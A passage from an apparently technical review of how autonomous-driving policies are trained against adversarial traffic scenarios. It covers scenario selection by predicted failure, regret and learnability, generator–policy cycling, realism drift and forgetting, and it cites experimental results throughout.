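Retraining cut the number of unsolvable scenarios from 606 to 20 and raised the share of solvable ones from 96.05% to 99.87%. The remaining scenarios stayed about as dangerous, with an average minimum time to collision of 0.577 seconds, compared with 0.582 before. Time to collision is how long two vehicles would take to hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. The candidate paths in a scene also stayed almost as far apart, at an average of 2.7 metres. In one type of scene, a car that had driven straight into the ego vehicle's side now cut in aggressively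 ahead of it.

These counts are consistent with a total of 15,360 paths, or 32 for each of the study's 480 scenes. Only about 4% of the original candidates were unsolvable, but the share was probably higher among the attacks CAT selected, because its score favours paths that hit the ego vehicle. The same expert labelled the training pairs and judged the result, so the drop to 20 shows that the predictor learned this expert's limits. A judge with different skills might find more than 20 paths unsolvable, or find many of the original 606 solvable.

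Other methods constrain an attacker that reacts during the drive. *Interactive Adversarial Scenario Generation for Autonomous Driving* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) describes one called Constrained-Adversarial Policy Optimization (CAPO). The attacking vehicles first learn to interact safely and complete ordinary driving tasks. An expert-driven ego vehicle then joins them, and they learn to attack it under a minimum safety constraint that protects it. CAPO produced more solvable scenarios and fewer unavoidable collisions than a baseline attacker, in encounters such as unprotected left turns and oncoming traffic. Fan and colleagues designed CAPO to generate tests, so their results cover the quality of the scenarios but not how well a policy drives after training on them.

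FREA, a generator that Chen and colleagues published in 2024, keeps the attacker inside a region where FREA estimates the ego vehicle still has a safe option. SAGE's rule that paths must stay on the road does not guarantee a safe option, because a car can make a legal, ordinary-looking lane change that leaves its neighbour no room.

### Ranking scenes by a fixed difficulty

Even among solvable scenes, some are too easy to be useful. In an early approach to this problem, Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues at Waymo (2022) gave each recorded scene a difficulty score before training began, in *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula*. Waymo routinely tests new planners by simulating them in recorded traffic. The team took 5,600 simulated scenes with a collision or near miss and 80,000 without one, and trained a network to distinguish the two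 groups using only the original recordings. The examples came from several planners in different regions, so the score reflects how hard a scene is in general, not just for one planner.

The method suits huge datasets of mostly uneventful driving. The training data contained more than five million ten-second segments, and in about half of a random sample, only the ego vehicle was moving. Bronstein and colleagues trained an imitation-based planner on a tenth of the data, giving more weight to difficult scenes. It had 15% fewer collisions and kept to its route 14% better than a planner trained on all the data.

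A fixed score saves compute because it doesn't require simulating the new policy, but it stays the same as the policy improves. Fixed ranking did not help in AlignADV's much smaller experiment. When scenes were ranked by predefined measures of complexity and risk, the crash rate in normal traffic was 14.70%, compared with 14.79% for random selection, and route completion was three points lower. One likely reason is that a few hundred scenes with attackers contain little empty road to discard, so ranking helped less than it did at Waymo.

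### CLIC: predicting where the current policy will fail

Niu and colleagues designed CLIC to update its difficulty estimates as the policy learns. It draws on a fixed library of 65,494 attacks in which one to four cars threaten the ego vehicle on a straight three-lane highway. An earlier generator had produced these attacks against a different policy, which crashed in 81% of them. An untrained policy got through 62% of the same scenarios. Attacks that exploit one policy's habits can be harmless to another, so a library needs sorting again for each new policy.

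Each of CLIC's ten rounds has three steps.

1. The current policy drives through 4,096 scenarios drawn at random from the library, and the program records whether it has an accident in each.
2. A small neural network learns to predict these outcomes from the starting positions and the movements of the other cars. It then estimates the probability of an accident in all 65,494 scenarios.
3. The program draws 128 training scenarios, each with a probability proportional to its predicted accident probability, and the policy trains on them.

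Testing the policy on 4,096 scenarios takes far less time than testing it on the whole library, and the network's predictions are fairly accurate. For an untrained policy, the network correctly predicted the outcome of 88% of unseen scenarios. Policy training took 83% of the six-hour run, so selection added little time.

Niu and colleagues tested whether the curriculum was tailored to the individual policy by partly blinding a trained policy to cars ahead on its left. The share of selected scenarios with a car in that position rose from 17% for the intact policy to 28% for the impaired one.

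They compared CLIC with other ways of choosing the 128 scenarios, using five training runs for each and testing on the whole library, which includes the training scenarios:

| Training scenarios | Success rate | Initial failures now solved | Initial successes kept | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIC | 79.8% | 62.3% | 90.3% | 28.9 |
| Failures only | 77.5% | 60.3% | 87.9% | 28.6 |
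| Half random, half failures | 76.4% | 58.4% | 87.2% | 30.8 |
| Fixed stages, by number of cars | 76.2% | 58.0% | 87.4% | 30.2 |
| Random | 75.4% | 55.5% | 87.4% | 31.4 |
| Fixed stages, by initial difficulty | 73.0% | 53.2% | 85.0% | 29.5 |

CLIC did best on all three measures of success. It beat random selection by 4.4 points and failures-only training by 2.2 points, though the 2.2-point difference is within the variation between runs. The result was also sensitive to settings. Giving the policy a slightly stronger incentive to explore lowered CLIC's success rate to 76.5%, below the 77.5% for failures-only training. A standard technique to keep the predictor from overfitting lowered it by the same amount.

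Some of the gain seems to have come from slower driving, since CLIC's policy averaged 28.9 metres per second and the randomly trained one averaged 31.4. CLIC's policy also steered and braked more abruptly.

The fixed stages ordered by difficulty did worse than random selection, although they used the same kind of predictor. The program computed those difficulties only once, for the untrained policy. This supports CLIC's central idea that the estimates must be updated as the policy changes.

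CLIC has no test for solvability, and this matters more as the policy improves. Suppose that 5% of a library is unsolvable and that the predictor is perfect. When the policy crashes in 20% of the scenarios, a quarter of its training is on unsolvable ones. When it crashes in 10%, that share rises to half. Selecting scenarios by predicted failure therefore depends on removing the unsolvable ones first, and AlignADV combines the two steps.

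### AlignADV's predictor

AlignADV also estimates success before each drive, but it gives the predictor a description of the policy. The researchers chose 149 traffic situations, some typical and some close to a collision. At regular intervals, the program records the steering and acceleration the policy would choose in each one. These 298 numbers, which the paper calls a behavioural fingerprint, describe how the policy drives, and collecting them requires no simulation.

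The predictor also needs information about the particular scene, so it receives 20 moments from the policy's previous drive there, including the most dangerous ones, along with the actions the updated policy would now take. For each moment, it also receives six estimates of future return. Two come from the policy's own value networks, which the learning algorithm uses to estimate returns. The other four come from the value networks of two expert policies, because a half-trained policy's own estimates are often too high.

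The predictor uses these inputs to estimate the probability p that the policy will succeed. It was trained before the main training began, on drives by policies saved at different stages of learning. Each example paired situations from an earlier policy's drive with the outcome for a later policy, to match the kind of forecast the program needs during the main training.

The forecasts were right 73% of the time, but they were more reliable in the cases that matter for selection. In the 10% of cases where the predictor was most confident of failure, the policy failed 88.5% of the time. Using only the lowest of the value estimates reduced this figure to 79.6%. The fingerprint contributed little, as the figure was still 87.4% without it.

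Every 25,000 training steps, the program computes p for each scenario in its library and sets the sampling weight to 1 − p, the predicted probability of failure. The policy therefore trains often on scenarios it will almost certainly fail and hardly ever on those it will almost certainly survive. CLIC uses the same weights.

The researchers compared this rule with three others. All four used the generator retrained for solvability, so only the selection differed:

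| Selection rule | Crash rate, normal traffic | Route completion, normal traffic | Crash rate, adversarial traffic | Steps to a crash rate below 16% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 14.79% | 77.84% | 33.27% | 692,842 |
| Fixed difficulty | 14.70% | 74.47% | 35.50% | 876,497 |
| Past results in each scene | 14.85% | 77.13% | 34.97% | 913,249 |
| Predicted difficulty | 11.80% | 79.30% | 31.37% | 564,274 |

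Choosing scenarios by prediction lowered the crash rate by three points. The policy also covered more of its route, so it did not avoid crashes by barely moving. Choosing scenarios by past results did no better than choosing at random. The researchers attribute this to the policy changing so quickly that its earlier results no longer reflect how it drives.

The test set had 98 scenes, so the difference between 14.79% and 11.80% amounts to about three crashes. The figures are averages over several training runs, with standard deviations of 2.6 and 1.8 points. The improvement is plausible, and it appears in adversarial traffic too, but the experiment is too small to measure it precisely.

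The complete method needed 40.6% fewer steps than CAT to bring the crash rate below 16%. The retrained generator with random selection needed 27.1% fewer, so solvability accounts for more of the reduction than prediction does. These figures cover only the main training run, not the expert's drives through thousands of candidate paths, the training of the two expert policies, or the simulations that produced the predictor's examples. A developer who trains many policies could spread this extra computation over all of them, but for a single policy it might cancel out the reduction.

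### Failure probability, regret and learnability

Besides failure probability, a scenario's value for training can be measured by regret, which is the difference between the best return any policy could achieve in the scenario and the return the current policy achieves. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques et al., 2020) used regret when training an agent to find its way through mazes, because an adversary rewarded only for the agent's failures could make the task impossible by walling off the goal. This problem also affects driving.

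Their method, PAIRED, adds a second agent, the antagonist, whose success earns the adversary a reward:

$$\text{regret}\;\approx\;\max_{\text{attempts}}J(\text{antagonist})\;-\;\operatorname{mean}_{\text{attempts}}J(\text{agent})$$

If the maze has no solution, both agents fail, the difference is zero and the adversary gets no reward. It gets the most reward from mazes that the antagonist can solve and the agent cannot. As the agent masters simple mazes, the adversary has to build harder ones. The antagonist plays the same role as the expert in AlignADV and has a similar limitation, because a solvable maze also scores zero if the antagonist has not learned to solve it. Training three learners together takes a lot of compute and may never converge.

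Another measure, learnability, is the product p(1 − p). It is largest when the policy succeeds half the time and falls to zero for scenarios that the policy always or never solves.

The three measures are easy to compare if success counts as 1 and failure as 0. The regret of a solvable scenario is then 1 − p, exactly the same as its failure probability, and the regret of an unsolvable one is zero. AlignADV's combination of a solvability filter with weights of 1 − p therefore approximates selection by regret. The table below gives the share of training that each rule would assign to four scenarios:

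| Scenario | Success probability p | By failure probability | By regret | By learnability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly mastered | 0.95 | 2% | 3% | 12% |
| Solved half the time | 0.50 | 20% | 34% | 65% |
| Very hard but solvable | 0.10 | 37% | 62% | 23% |
| Unsolvable | 0 | 41% | 0% | 0% |

Failure probability and regret differ only in how they rank unsolvable scenarios. Very hard but solvable scenarios rank high by regret, because the policy has the most to gain from them, but low by learnability, because the policy rarely succeeds in them and so has few good drives to learn from. Whether regret or learnability is the better measure depends on whether the policy can learn from rare successes, which none of the driving studies has tested directly.

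In practice nobody knows the best possible return in a traffic scene, so researchers estimate regret from the policy's own value network. *Prioritized Level Replay* (2020) uses the size of the network's prediction errors as a sign of what the policy could still learn from a scenario, or its learning potential. The error at time step k is

$$\delta_k=r_k+\gamma V(s_{k+1})-V(s_k)$$

where V is the predicted return from a state. In a scenario that the policy has mastered, events go as predicted and the errors are small. In a hopeless one they are also small, but only after the network has learned to expect the crash. Until then, an unavoidable crash comes as a large surprise and gets a high score.

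A common correction counts only the errors where the outcome was better than predicted. In *Automatic Curriculum Learning for Driving Scenarios*, Abouelazm, Weinstein and colleagues (2025) used this version to train a camera-based policy at intersections without traffic lights. Their program repeatedly makes small changes to the most useful scenarios, such as adding a car or changing a car's speed. In the densest traffic at intersections not used in training, the policy reached its destination in 56% of scenarios, compared with 35% after training on random scenarios. It collided less often (44% compared with 65%) and drove slightly faster, so the improvement did not come from timid driving.

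Koprulu, Paz and colleagues (2026) made the largest comparison of these measures in *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving*. They trained on 1,000, 10,000 and 80,000 Waymo scenes in a simulator where one policy controls all the vehicles. With 1,000 scenes, prioritised selection reached a 99% success rate a billion steps earlier than random selection and took 77% less time. With 80,000 scenes, selection by learnability needed 72% fewer steps. Success means reaching the goal, and a drive continues after a collision, so the 99% includes some vehicles that crashed.

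Selection by estimated regret moved towards crowded scenes, and selection by learnability moved towards scenes with few vehicles. The second shift arises partly because Koprulu and colleagues calculate p as the share of vehicles in a scene that reach their goals. If one car fails in a scene of two, p is 0.5 and learnability is 0.25, but if one car fails in a scene of twenty, p is 0.95 and learnability is about 0.05.

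No measure was best at every scale. The version that counts all prediction errors barely improved on random selection with 1,000 scenes, because collisions and road departures inflated its scores. Even selecting scenes by how far the vehicles departed from human driving sped up training, although such measures do not directly measure success. Avoiding scenes the policy has already mastered may therefore matter more than the exact formula. However, these scenes had no deliberate attackers and few could have been unsolvable, so the experiment did not test the case where the choice of measure matters most.

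### How many scenarios to keep, and which to delete

A generator that runs throughout training produces more scenarios than a program can usefully store. AlignADV starts with 382 recorded training scenes and keeps at most five adversarial variants of each, so its library never exceeds 2,292 scenarios, counting recorded scenes and variants together. When a scene already has five variants, a new one replaces the oldest, because older attacks targeted an earlier version of the policy and are probably out of date.

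The program replaces attacks quickly. The chance that a training drive uses a newly generated attack rises from zero at the start to 90% halfway through training and stays there. Because drives last at most nine seconds, the second half of training produces at least 5,000 new attacks, an average of about 13 per scene. The program deletes most of them before training ends, even if they still defeat the policy, and the policy may forget what it learned from them.

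This schedule also limits the predictor, for most of the later drives, to choosing which recorded scene to attack next. A new attack replaces the scenario that the program just selected, and the policy trains on the attack immediately, before the predictor has scored it.

Abouelazm and colleagues delete scenarios by usefulness instead of age. Their library holds 1,000 scenarios, and a new one enters only if its score for learning potential exceeds the lowest in the library. Scores go out of date as the policy changes, so the program gives some priority to scenarios it has not used for a long time, which refreshes their scores.

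Koprulu and colleagues found no need to delete recorded scenes from the library. A library as large as the training set worked well at every scale, while a small one led to more collisions and road departures early in training. An adversarial loop cannot keep every scenario, because it never stops generating new ones. Koprulu and colleagues also recommend spreading the selection over many scenes instead of concentrating on those with the highest scores, because a single update can change the policy enough to make those scores wrong.

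### Searching for the training distribution itself

All of these rules assume that some property of a scenario, such as its difficulty or regret, predicts how much the policy will learn from it. Ye and colleagues tested a method that avoids this assumption by training policies on different mixtures of scenarios and keeping the mixtures whose policies drive best.

*Lamarck's Driving School* uses an evolutionary search to choose mixtures of training scenarios. It describes each mixture by features such as traffic density, starting speed, road layout and typical time to collision. The search runs for 12 generations, with ten candidate mixtures in each. A policy trains on each mixture for 25,000 steps, then drives through 100 evaluation scenes and is scored on its successes, collisions and road departures. The search keeps the best mixtures, combines them and makes random changes to produce the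 next generation. It also passes on the trained policies, so each new policy starts with its parent's skills. The paper's title refers to this inheritance of acquired abilities.

A complete search takes 3 million training steps, ten times as many as an ordinary run in the study. Ye and colleagues therefore averaged the successful mixtures into a fixed schedule of six stages that other policies can follow without a new search:

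| Training steps | Main features of the traffic |
|---|---|
| 0–25,000 | Dense traffic with short gaps |
| 25,000–75,000 | Smooth movement with wide gaps |
| 75,000–150,000 | Fast, dense and changeable traffic |
| 150,000–250,000 | Sparse traffic on complex road layouts |
| 250,000–275,000 | Slow traffic with large safety margins |
| 275,000–300,000 | Calm, steady traffic |

Traffic is most hectic in the third stage and training ends with calm driving, so the schedule does not progress from easy to hard. An adversarial loop, by contrast, keeps scenarios difficult until the end.

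On 100 Waymo test scenes, policies trained with the schedule collided in 13.2% of cases, compared with 16.2% for CAT and 15.2% for a conventional easy-to-hard curriculum. On 83 scenes from nuScenes, another collection of recorded traffic, they left the road half as often as CAT's policies but collided slightly more, at 21.9% versus 20.0%. The combined score was 82.7 out of 100 for the schedule and 80.1 for CAT.

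The search chose its mixtures by their results on 50 Waymo and 50 nuScenes evaluation scenes, which gave the schedule an advantage over the other methods because it reflects information from both datasets, although the final test scenes were separate. The schedule also comes from a single search, and a second one might have found different stages. When Ye and colleagues replaced the search with random mixtures, the score fell from 84.0 to 71.8. Policies trained only on unaltered recordings scored 78.6, so an unsuitable mixture can be worse than no generated traffic, although this comparison also rests on one run for each version.

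## How the training traffic drifts as policy and generator adapt to each other

The traffic in an adversarial loop drifts in two ways. First, as the policy improves, its old failures disappear and the generator has to find new ones. This is the purpose of the loop, although the failures can cycle back to earlier ones. Second, the generated traffic can move away from real traffic, because a stronger policy rarely fails in ordinary situations and the generator has to search among stranger ones. This is a side effect, and the usual measures of realism detect only part of it.

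### Best responses that never settle

Suppose a policy has only two ways to respond to nearby traffic: it can hold its speed, or it can yield early by braking. The generator has two attacks, a cut-in from the next lane and a tailgater, a car that follows much too closely. Braking early makes room for the cut-in but exposes the ego vehicle to the car behind. Let the crash probabilities be:

| Policy | Cut-in | Tailgater |
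|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Yield early | 0.1 | 0.6 |

If the policy starts by holding its speed, the generator's best attack is the cut-in, and the policy crashes 60% of the time. Training switches the policy to yielding early, and the crash rate drops to 10%. The generator then switches to tailgaters, which brings the rate back to 60%. The policy returns to holding its speed, the generator returns to cut-ins, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. Every policy update cuts the crash rate by 50 points, but after a hundred rounds the policy is no better than it was at first.

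A policy that chooses at random does better. If it holds its speed with probability p, it crashes with probability 0.1 + 0.5p against cut-ins and 0.6 − 0.5p against tailgaters. At p = 0.5 both probabilities are 0.35, so the generator gains nothing by switching attacks. Any other value of p raises the worst-case crash probability. If the generator also mixes its attacks evenly, the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can improve by changing only its own strategy.

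Choosing at random makes sense only if the policy cannot tell the attacks apart. A policy that recognises them can yield to cut-ins and hold its speed ahead of tailgaters, which gives a crash probability of 0.1 in both cases. If it recognises the attack with probability a, it crashes with probability 0.6 − 0.5a, which is 0.35 when it guesses (a = 0.5) and 0.15 at 90% accuracy.

Cycling in driving may therefore reflect limited memory or capacity rather than a true conflict between the skills. The policy in CAT receives laser distances for only one moment at a time, which do not show how fast a gap is closing. A network may also forget one response while learning the other. A true conflict would arise if one car cut in while another followed closely, because neither response suits both. CAT and ADV-0 alter only one car per scene, so they do not deliberately create this combination.

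### The Stackelberg Driver Model

The policy can avoid the cycle by anticipating the generator's reaction. In the Stackelberg Driver Model of Niu and colleagues, the policy is the leader, chosen on the assumption that the traffic will follow with its best response. In the cut-in game, a leader restricted to one fixed response would crash 60% of the time, whichever response it chose. A leader that can mix its responses would choose the even mix and keep it.

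Let θ stand for the policy's parameters, ψ for those of the traffic, and L₁ and L₂ for their losses, which each side tries to reduce. The policy follows the total derivative

$$\frac{dL_1}{d\theta}=\nabla_\theta L_1-\nabla_\theta\nabla_\psi L_2\,\left[\nabla_\psi^2 L_2\right]^{-1}\nabla_\psi L_1$$

The first term is the ordinary gradient, which treats the traffic as fixed. The second estimates how the traffic's best response would shift if the policy changed slightly, and how much that shift would worsen the policy's performance. The traffic's update uses only its ordinary gradient.

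Niu and colleagues took starting positions from highD, a collection of drone recordings of German motorways, and ran the game in the traffic simulator SUMO with two or six vehicles. They first trained the policy in SUMO's ordinary traffic until it stopped improving. In the main setting, they then updated the policy five times for each update of the traffic. They rewarded the traffic for slowing or hitting the ego vehicle and penalized it when background cars hit each other. They also added a small reward for the policy's expected return, to discourage attacks far beyond the policy's current ability.

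With six vehicles, averaged over three training runs, the results were:

| Training method | Policy's crash rate in ordinary SUMO traffic | Pretrained policy's crash rate in the learned traffic | Collisions between background cars in the same test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic only | 12.4% | – | – |
| Policy leads | 15.7% | 33.2% | 56.4% |
| Both move at once | 57.0% | 6.9% | 93.5% |
| Players take turns | 61.5% | 1.9% | 98.1% |
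| Traffic leads | 80.3% | 16.5% | 72.9% |

The order of play made a large difference. In the three other games, the policy became far worse at ordinary driving, probably because the background cars mostly crashed into each other and left the policy little normal traffic to learn from. The version in which the traffic leads also used different update rates and gave the traffic no credit for the policy's return. Neither change alone explains the gap, since the main method's crash rate stayed below 18% with either one.

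The main method still did worse in ordinary traffic than training without a game, and with two vehicles the difference was larger, at 10.3% compared with 3.4%. In its own learned traffic, the trained policy crashed in 13.4% of drives, but background cars collided with each other in 68.6%. Niu and colleagues dismiss the low crash rates of two rival methods because such collisions end a drive before the policy can crash. The same objection applies, less strongly, to their own 13.4% figure.

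Niu and colleagues also tested policies from several stages of training against traffic from several stages, which is a direct way to look for cycling. Later traffic caused more crashes for a given policy. It is less clear whether the policy improved. They write that its collision rate "remained elevated" against traffic of the same difficulty, but they also conclude that the policy kept improving.

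### Training against several adversaries

A policy can also overfit to the one adversary it trains with. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du et al., 2020) illustrates this with a robot that learns to walk east while an adversary supplies the wind. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to lean north, and it may fall when the wind stops or turns. Adding randomness to the adversary does not help much, because standard methods draw its force from a single bell curve, which can represent a north wind with some variation but not a strong wind that comes from either north or south.

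Their remedy is to train several adversaries from different random starting points and draw one at random for each trial. If the robot becomes too specialised against one adversary, another can exploit the weakness. In the cut-in game, a population with one adversary of each kind would expose the policy to both attacks throughout training, so the policy could not settle on a response to only one.

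Vinitsky and colleagues tested the idea on simulated walking robots, with adversaries that could add small disturbances to the robot's movements. They trained several robots separately and then swapped their adversaries. Robots trained with one adversary did well against their own but very badly against any other, while robots trained with three did well against all of them. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the average reward in eight new tests with altered friction was 472 without an adversary, 913 with one and 1,598 with three. The gains were much smaller on a four-legged robot, at 10.2% with one adversary and 12.5% with three.

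Using more than three adversaries brought no further benefit on Hopper. This may be because the total amount of training was fixed, so each adversary in a larger population trained less. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) found that robustness increased with population size in two simple environments. It measured robustness by how long a new attacker had to train before it could exploit the policy.

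Driving policies show a milder form of this overfitting. In *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, policies trained with CAT had the lowest crash rate in CAT's scenarios (29.8%) but crashed 38.9% of the time in the hand-written rule's scenarios, where policies trained with the rule had the lowest rate (29.3%). Policies trained with SAGE came second in both tests, crashing 30.7% of the time in CAT's scenarios and 33.4% in the rule's. SAGE's gradual increase in aggressiveness may work somewhat like a population, although the differences between SAGE and the best policies are within the variation between runs.

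Vinitsky and colleagues ask whether a single adversary would be enough if it could represent a true mixture of attacks. ADV-0's generator comes close to this because its random draw can produce both cut-ins and sudden braking. CAT always takes the top-scoring path, so the variety of its attacks depends on changes in the policy's recent drives.

### ADV-0's convergence theorem

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* includes a proof that an idealised version of ADV-0 settles down. In this version, the generator's price for departing from the traffic prior also counts towards V(s), the policy's expected return from state s. One round of training replaces V with

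$$(\mathcal{T}V)(s)=\max_a\left[-\tau\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim g_0}\exp\!\left(-\frac{r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]}{\tau}\right)\right]$$

where g₀ is the traffic prior, y is the other car's path, s′ is the next state, which depends on y, and τ is the temperature. The expression in brackets is a soft minimum. It averages over the prior's paths but gives most weight to those that are worst for the policy.

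The proof compares two estimates of V that differ by at most d in any state. Future values are multiplied by γ in the formula, and neither the soft minimum nor the maximum can enlarge a difference, so after one round the estimates differ by at most γd. Repeated rounds therefore lead to the same answer from any starting point. By the theorem, that answer is the unique Nash equilibrium of the idealised game. At γ = 0.99, each round is guaranteed to shrink the error by at least 1%, so reducing it to a hundredth could take about 460 rounds.

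The theorem assumes exact inner optimisation, where the generator finds its best response every time, but the real generator chooses among 32 candidates using estimated returns. The theorem also assumes exact policy improvement, whereas real training adjusts a neural network in small steps from a limited number of drives. Finally, the idealised updates include the generator's penalty in the policy's value, but the real policy update leaves it out. ADV-0 acknowledges these differences and presents the theorem as a description of the ideal game.

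The order of the updates also matters. In the formula, the policy chooses each action after accounting for the generator's response, much like a Stackelberg leader. The program instead trains each side while the other stays fixed, and alternating exact best responses can cycle even with the penalty. In the cut-in game, take a prior that gives both attacks equal probability and set τ = 1, with crash probability as the generator's reward. Against a policy that holds its speed, the generator now uses cut-ins 62% of the time. The policy's best response is still to yield every time, after which the generator uses tailgaters 62% of the time. The cycle continues, though the crash rate swings between 0.41 and 0.29 instead of between 0.6 and 0.1. Smaller policy updates may damp the cycle, but the theorem does not cover them.

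ADV-0's experiments show no sign of severe cycling. None of its five two-million-step runs diverged. Policies trained with a retrained generator also earned more reward than those trained with a fixed one, both against the fixed generator (44.6 vs. 41.0) and against the retrained one (43.5 vs. 39.0). If they had merely exchanged one skill for another, they would probably have done worse against the fixed generator. However, both generators come from the same predictor, so their attacks have much in common.

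### Keeping generated traffic close to real traffic

The price for leaving the prior is usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D(g\,\|\,g_0)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim g}\left[\log\frac{g(y)}{g_0(y)}\right]$$

where g is the current generator's distribution of paths. Because of the logarithm, the divergence grows slowly as the generator moves towards unlikely paths. Raising a manoeuvre from 1% of all paths to 50% costs 1.6 units. Starting from 0.01%, a hundred times rarer, costs 3.9.

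Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation as Evolution*, apply the same penalty to a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into traffic movements in many small steps. Their method adds a push u at each step to steer the result towards a crash. For this kind of model, the divergence from ordinary traffic equals the average total of the squared pushes, each scaled by the noise σ at that step:

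$$D=\mathbb{E}\left[\int \tfrac{1}{2}\left\|\frac{u_t}{\sigma_t}\right\|^2dt\right]$$

The method applies the adversarial pushes to a few vehicles that could plausibly affect the ego vehicle, which keeps the rest of the traffic closer to normal. The attack gets stronger with each round of training. Early rounds expose basic errors in nearly ordinary traffic, and later rounds search further from it, so some drift from real traffic is part of the design.

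Researchers measure the drift in two main ways. The first is the log-likelihood of the generated paths under the original predictor. ADV-0's paths have lower and more widely spread log-likelihoods than CAT's, as expected from a generator that searches for rare behaviour. The second is the Wasserstein distance between two histograms, such as the accelerations of real and generated cars. This distance is the average amount by which the values in one histogram must shift to match the other. If every generated car drove 2 metres per second faster than its real counterpart, the distance for speed would be 2 metres per second.

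The measures sometimes conflict. When the ego vehicle followed its recorded path, SAGE at its most aggressive setting had a penalty of 1.4 for unnatural behaviour, compared with 8.9 for CAT. Yet SAGE had larger Wasserstein distances than CAT for acceleration (2.10 versus 1.56) and speed (8.1 versus 7.2), and a smaller distance only for yaw, the turning of the vehicle. As SAGE became more aggressive, its distances for acceleration and yaw increased while its distance for speed fell. The SAGE paper interprets the larger distances as a sign of coherent but rare behaviour, though traffic that never occurs in reality could also produce them.

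### What the measures miss

A histogram of one quantity doesn't show how often its values occur together with those of another. Suppose that recorded cars change lanes in 5% of scenes and have another car close beside them in 5%, but almost never both at once. A generator could put the lane change and the neighbouring car into the same 5% of scenes. Both histograms would stay the same and both Wasserstein distances would be zero, although every lane change would be into an occupied lane.

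Results from Stoler and colleagues suggest that this limitation matters in practice. Their realism score, an average of Wasserstein distances, was 0.056 for ordinary recordings and only 0.069 for real scenes selected for their danger. Because the score differs so little between ordinary and dangerous scenes, a generated scene with a good score could still contain a combination of movements that almost never happens.

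Log-likelihood can account for some combinations, because the predictor's input includes the map and the first second of everyone's movement, but not the ego vehicle's later behavior. Once the policy drives differently from the recorded human, the predictor may assign a high probability to a path that a real driver would have abandoned on seeing the ego vehicle in the way.

The prior also comes from recordings with very few crashes. If a type of encounter occurs once in a million scenes, a collection of 100,000 scenes will probably contain no example of it. The predictor's probability for that encounter is then extrapolated from other situations. A low likelihood may mean that a movement is absurd, or only that the recordings missed it.

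These measures also don't capture how often attacks occur. If a policy encounters a cut-in on almost every drive, its training traffic is unrealistic, even if each cut-in is plausible on its own.

### Tight limits and loose limits

A tight limit on divergence keeps the traffic believable but leaves rare failures unfound. A loose one finds more failures, but some of them belong to traffic that does not exist, and the policy may give up ordinary driving skill to avoid them. Guo and colleagues compared several generators on recorded scenes from nuScenes. Their realism score uses Wasserstein distances and is higher for more realistic traffic:

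| Generator | Realism score | Scenes with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| CTG | 0.80 | 1.2% |
| Guo and colleagues' method | 0.74 | 60.3% |
| STRIVE | 0.61 | 51.3% |

CTG, a diffusion model, stayed closest to real traffic and found almost no failures. STRIVE found many, but its traffic moved much less realistically. Guo and colleagues' method found more failures than STRIVE with more realistic traffic, so a better search can reduce the trade-off between realism and finding failures.

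Guidance towards feasible driving and guidance towards a crash still conflicted within the generator. With feasibility guidance alone, 3.6% of scenes ended in a collision and the realism score was 0.765. With crash guidance alone, 87.9% of scenes ended in a collision, the realism score was 0.729, and vehicles left the road more often. Combining the two gave a collision rate of 51.4% and a realism score of 0.746.

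The right limit also changes during training. As the policy improves, a generator under a fixed limit finds fewer failures to train it on. Loosening the limit restores the supply of failures but moves the traffic further from the recordings. The Stackelberg Driver Model shows the drawback of weak attacks. When Niu and colleagues gave the traffic much more credit for the policy's return, its attacks became weaker, and the pretrained policy crashed in 18.9% of drives instead of 33.2%. The policy trained in this gentler traffic crashed in 11.5% of ordinary drives, slightly less often than the one trained without a game.

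### Drift over many rounds

A brief search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no driving experiment that measures the drift from real traffic round by round. Guo and colleagues train in rounds and describe the data as continuously shifting, but report realism only for the generator as a whole. ADV-0 comes closest, with a single measurement after two million training steps. The divergence was 0.11 for CAT, 0.18 for ADV-0 with a fixed generator and 0.27 with a retrained one. CAT's predictor never changes, so its drift presumably comes from the selection of attacks. A single measurement cannot show whether the drift had levelled off or was still growing.

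A value of 0.27 still allows large changes in frequency. If it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence in nats, a manoeuvre that makes up one in a million paths under the prior could rise to about 3% of the generated ones. The limit would therefore allow extremely rare attacks, but the generator has to find them first. If it drew 32 candidates at random in each of 400 scenes, a one-in-a-million manoeuvre would appear on average once in about 78 passes through the training set.

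## Forgetting: how updates erase earlier driving skills and what limits the loss

As the generated traffic drifts, the policy gets less practice in situations it used to handle, and later updates can weaken the skills it learned there. The training crash rate will not reflect the loss if the generator has stopped producing those situations.

### How an update erases a skill

A neural network uses the same weights for different skills, so the weights that determine how a driving policy reacts to a cut-in also help determine how it follows a slow lorry. Nolle, Cusack and colleagues explain in *Continual Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) that training on a new task changes these shared weights, which can change the policy's behaviour in earlier tasks.

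Let g_new be the gradient of the average return in the new scenarios and g_old the gradient in the old ones. One training step moves the weights by η g_new, where η is the step size, and the return in the old scenarios changes by about

$$\Delta J_{\text{old}}\;\approx\;\eta\;g_{\text{old}}\cdot g_{\text{new}}$$

The product is positive when the two sets of scenarios require similar weight changes and negative when they require opposite changes. When it is positive, training on one set helps with the other. The training step does not use g_old because the batch contains no old scenarios.

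This estimate leaves out part of the loss. In scenarios that the policy has fully mastered, the return is at a peak and g_old is zero. Moving the weights away from the peak still lowers the return, roughly in proportion to the square of the distance. Ten equal steps in one direction therefore lower the return about a hundred times as much as one step, so a skill can survive the first few updates and then disappear quickly.

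Learning algorithms differ in how long they keep using old experience. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is on-policy, meaning it learns only from drives by the current policy and discards them after each round. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) is off-policy and keeps training on past experience, which it stores in a replay buffer. But the buffer has a fixed size, so new experience eventually replaces the old.

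### Measuring what a policy has lost

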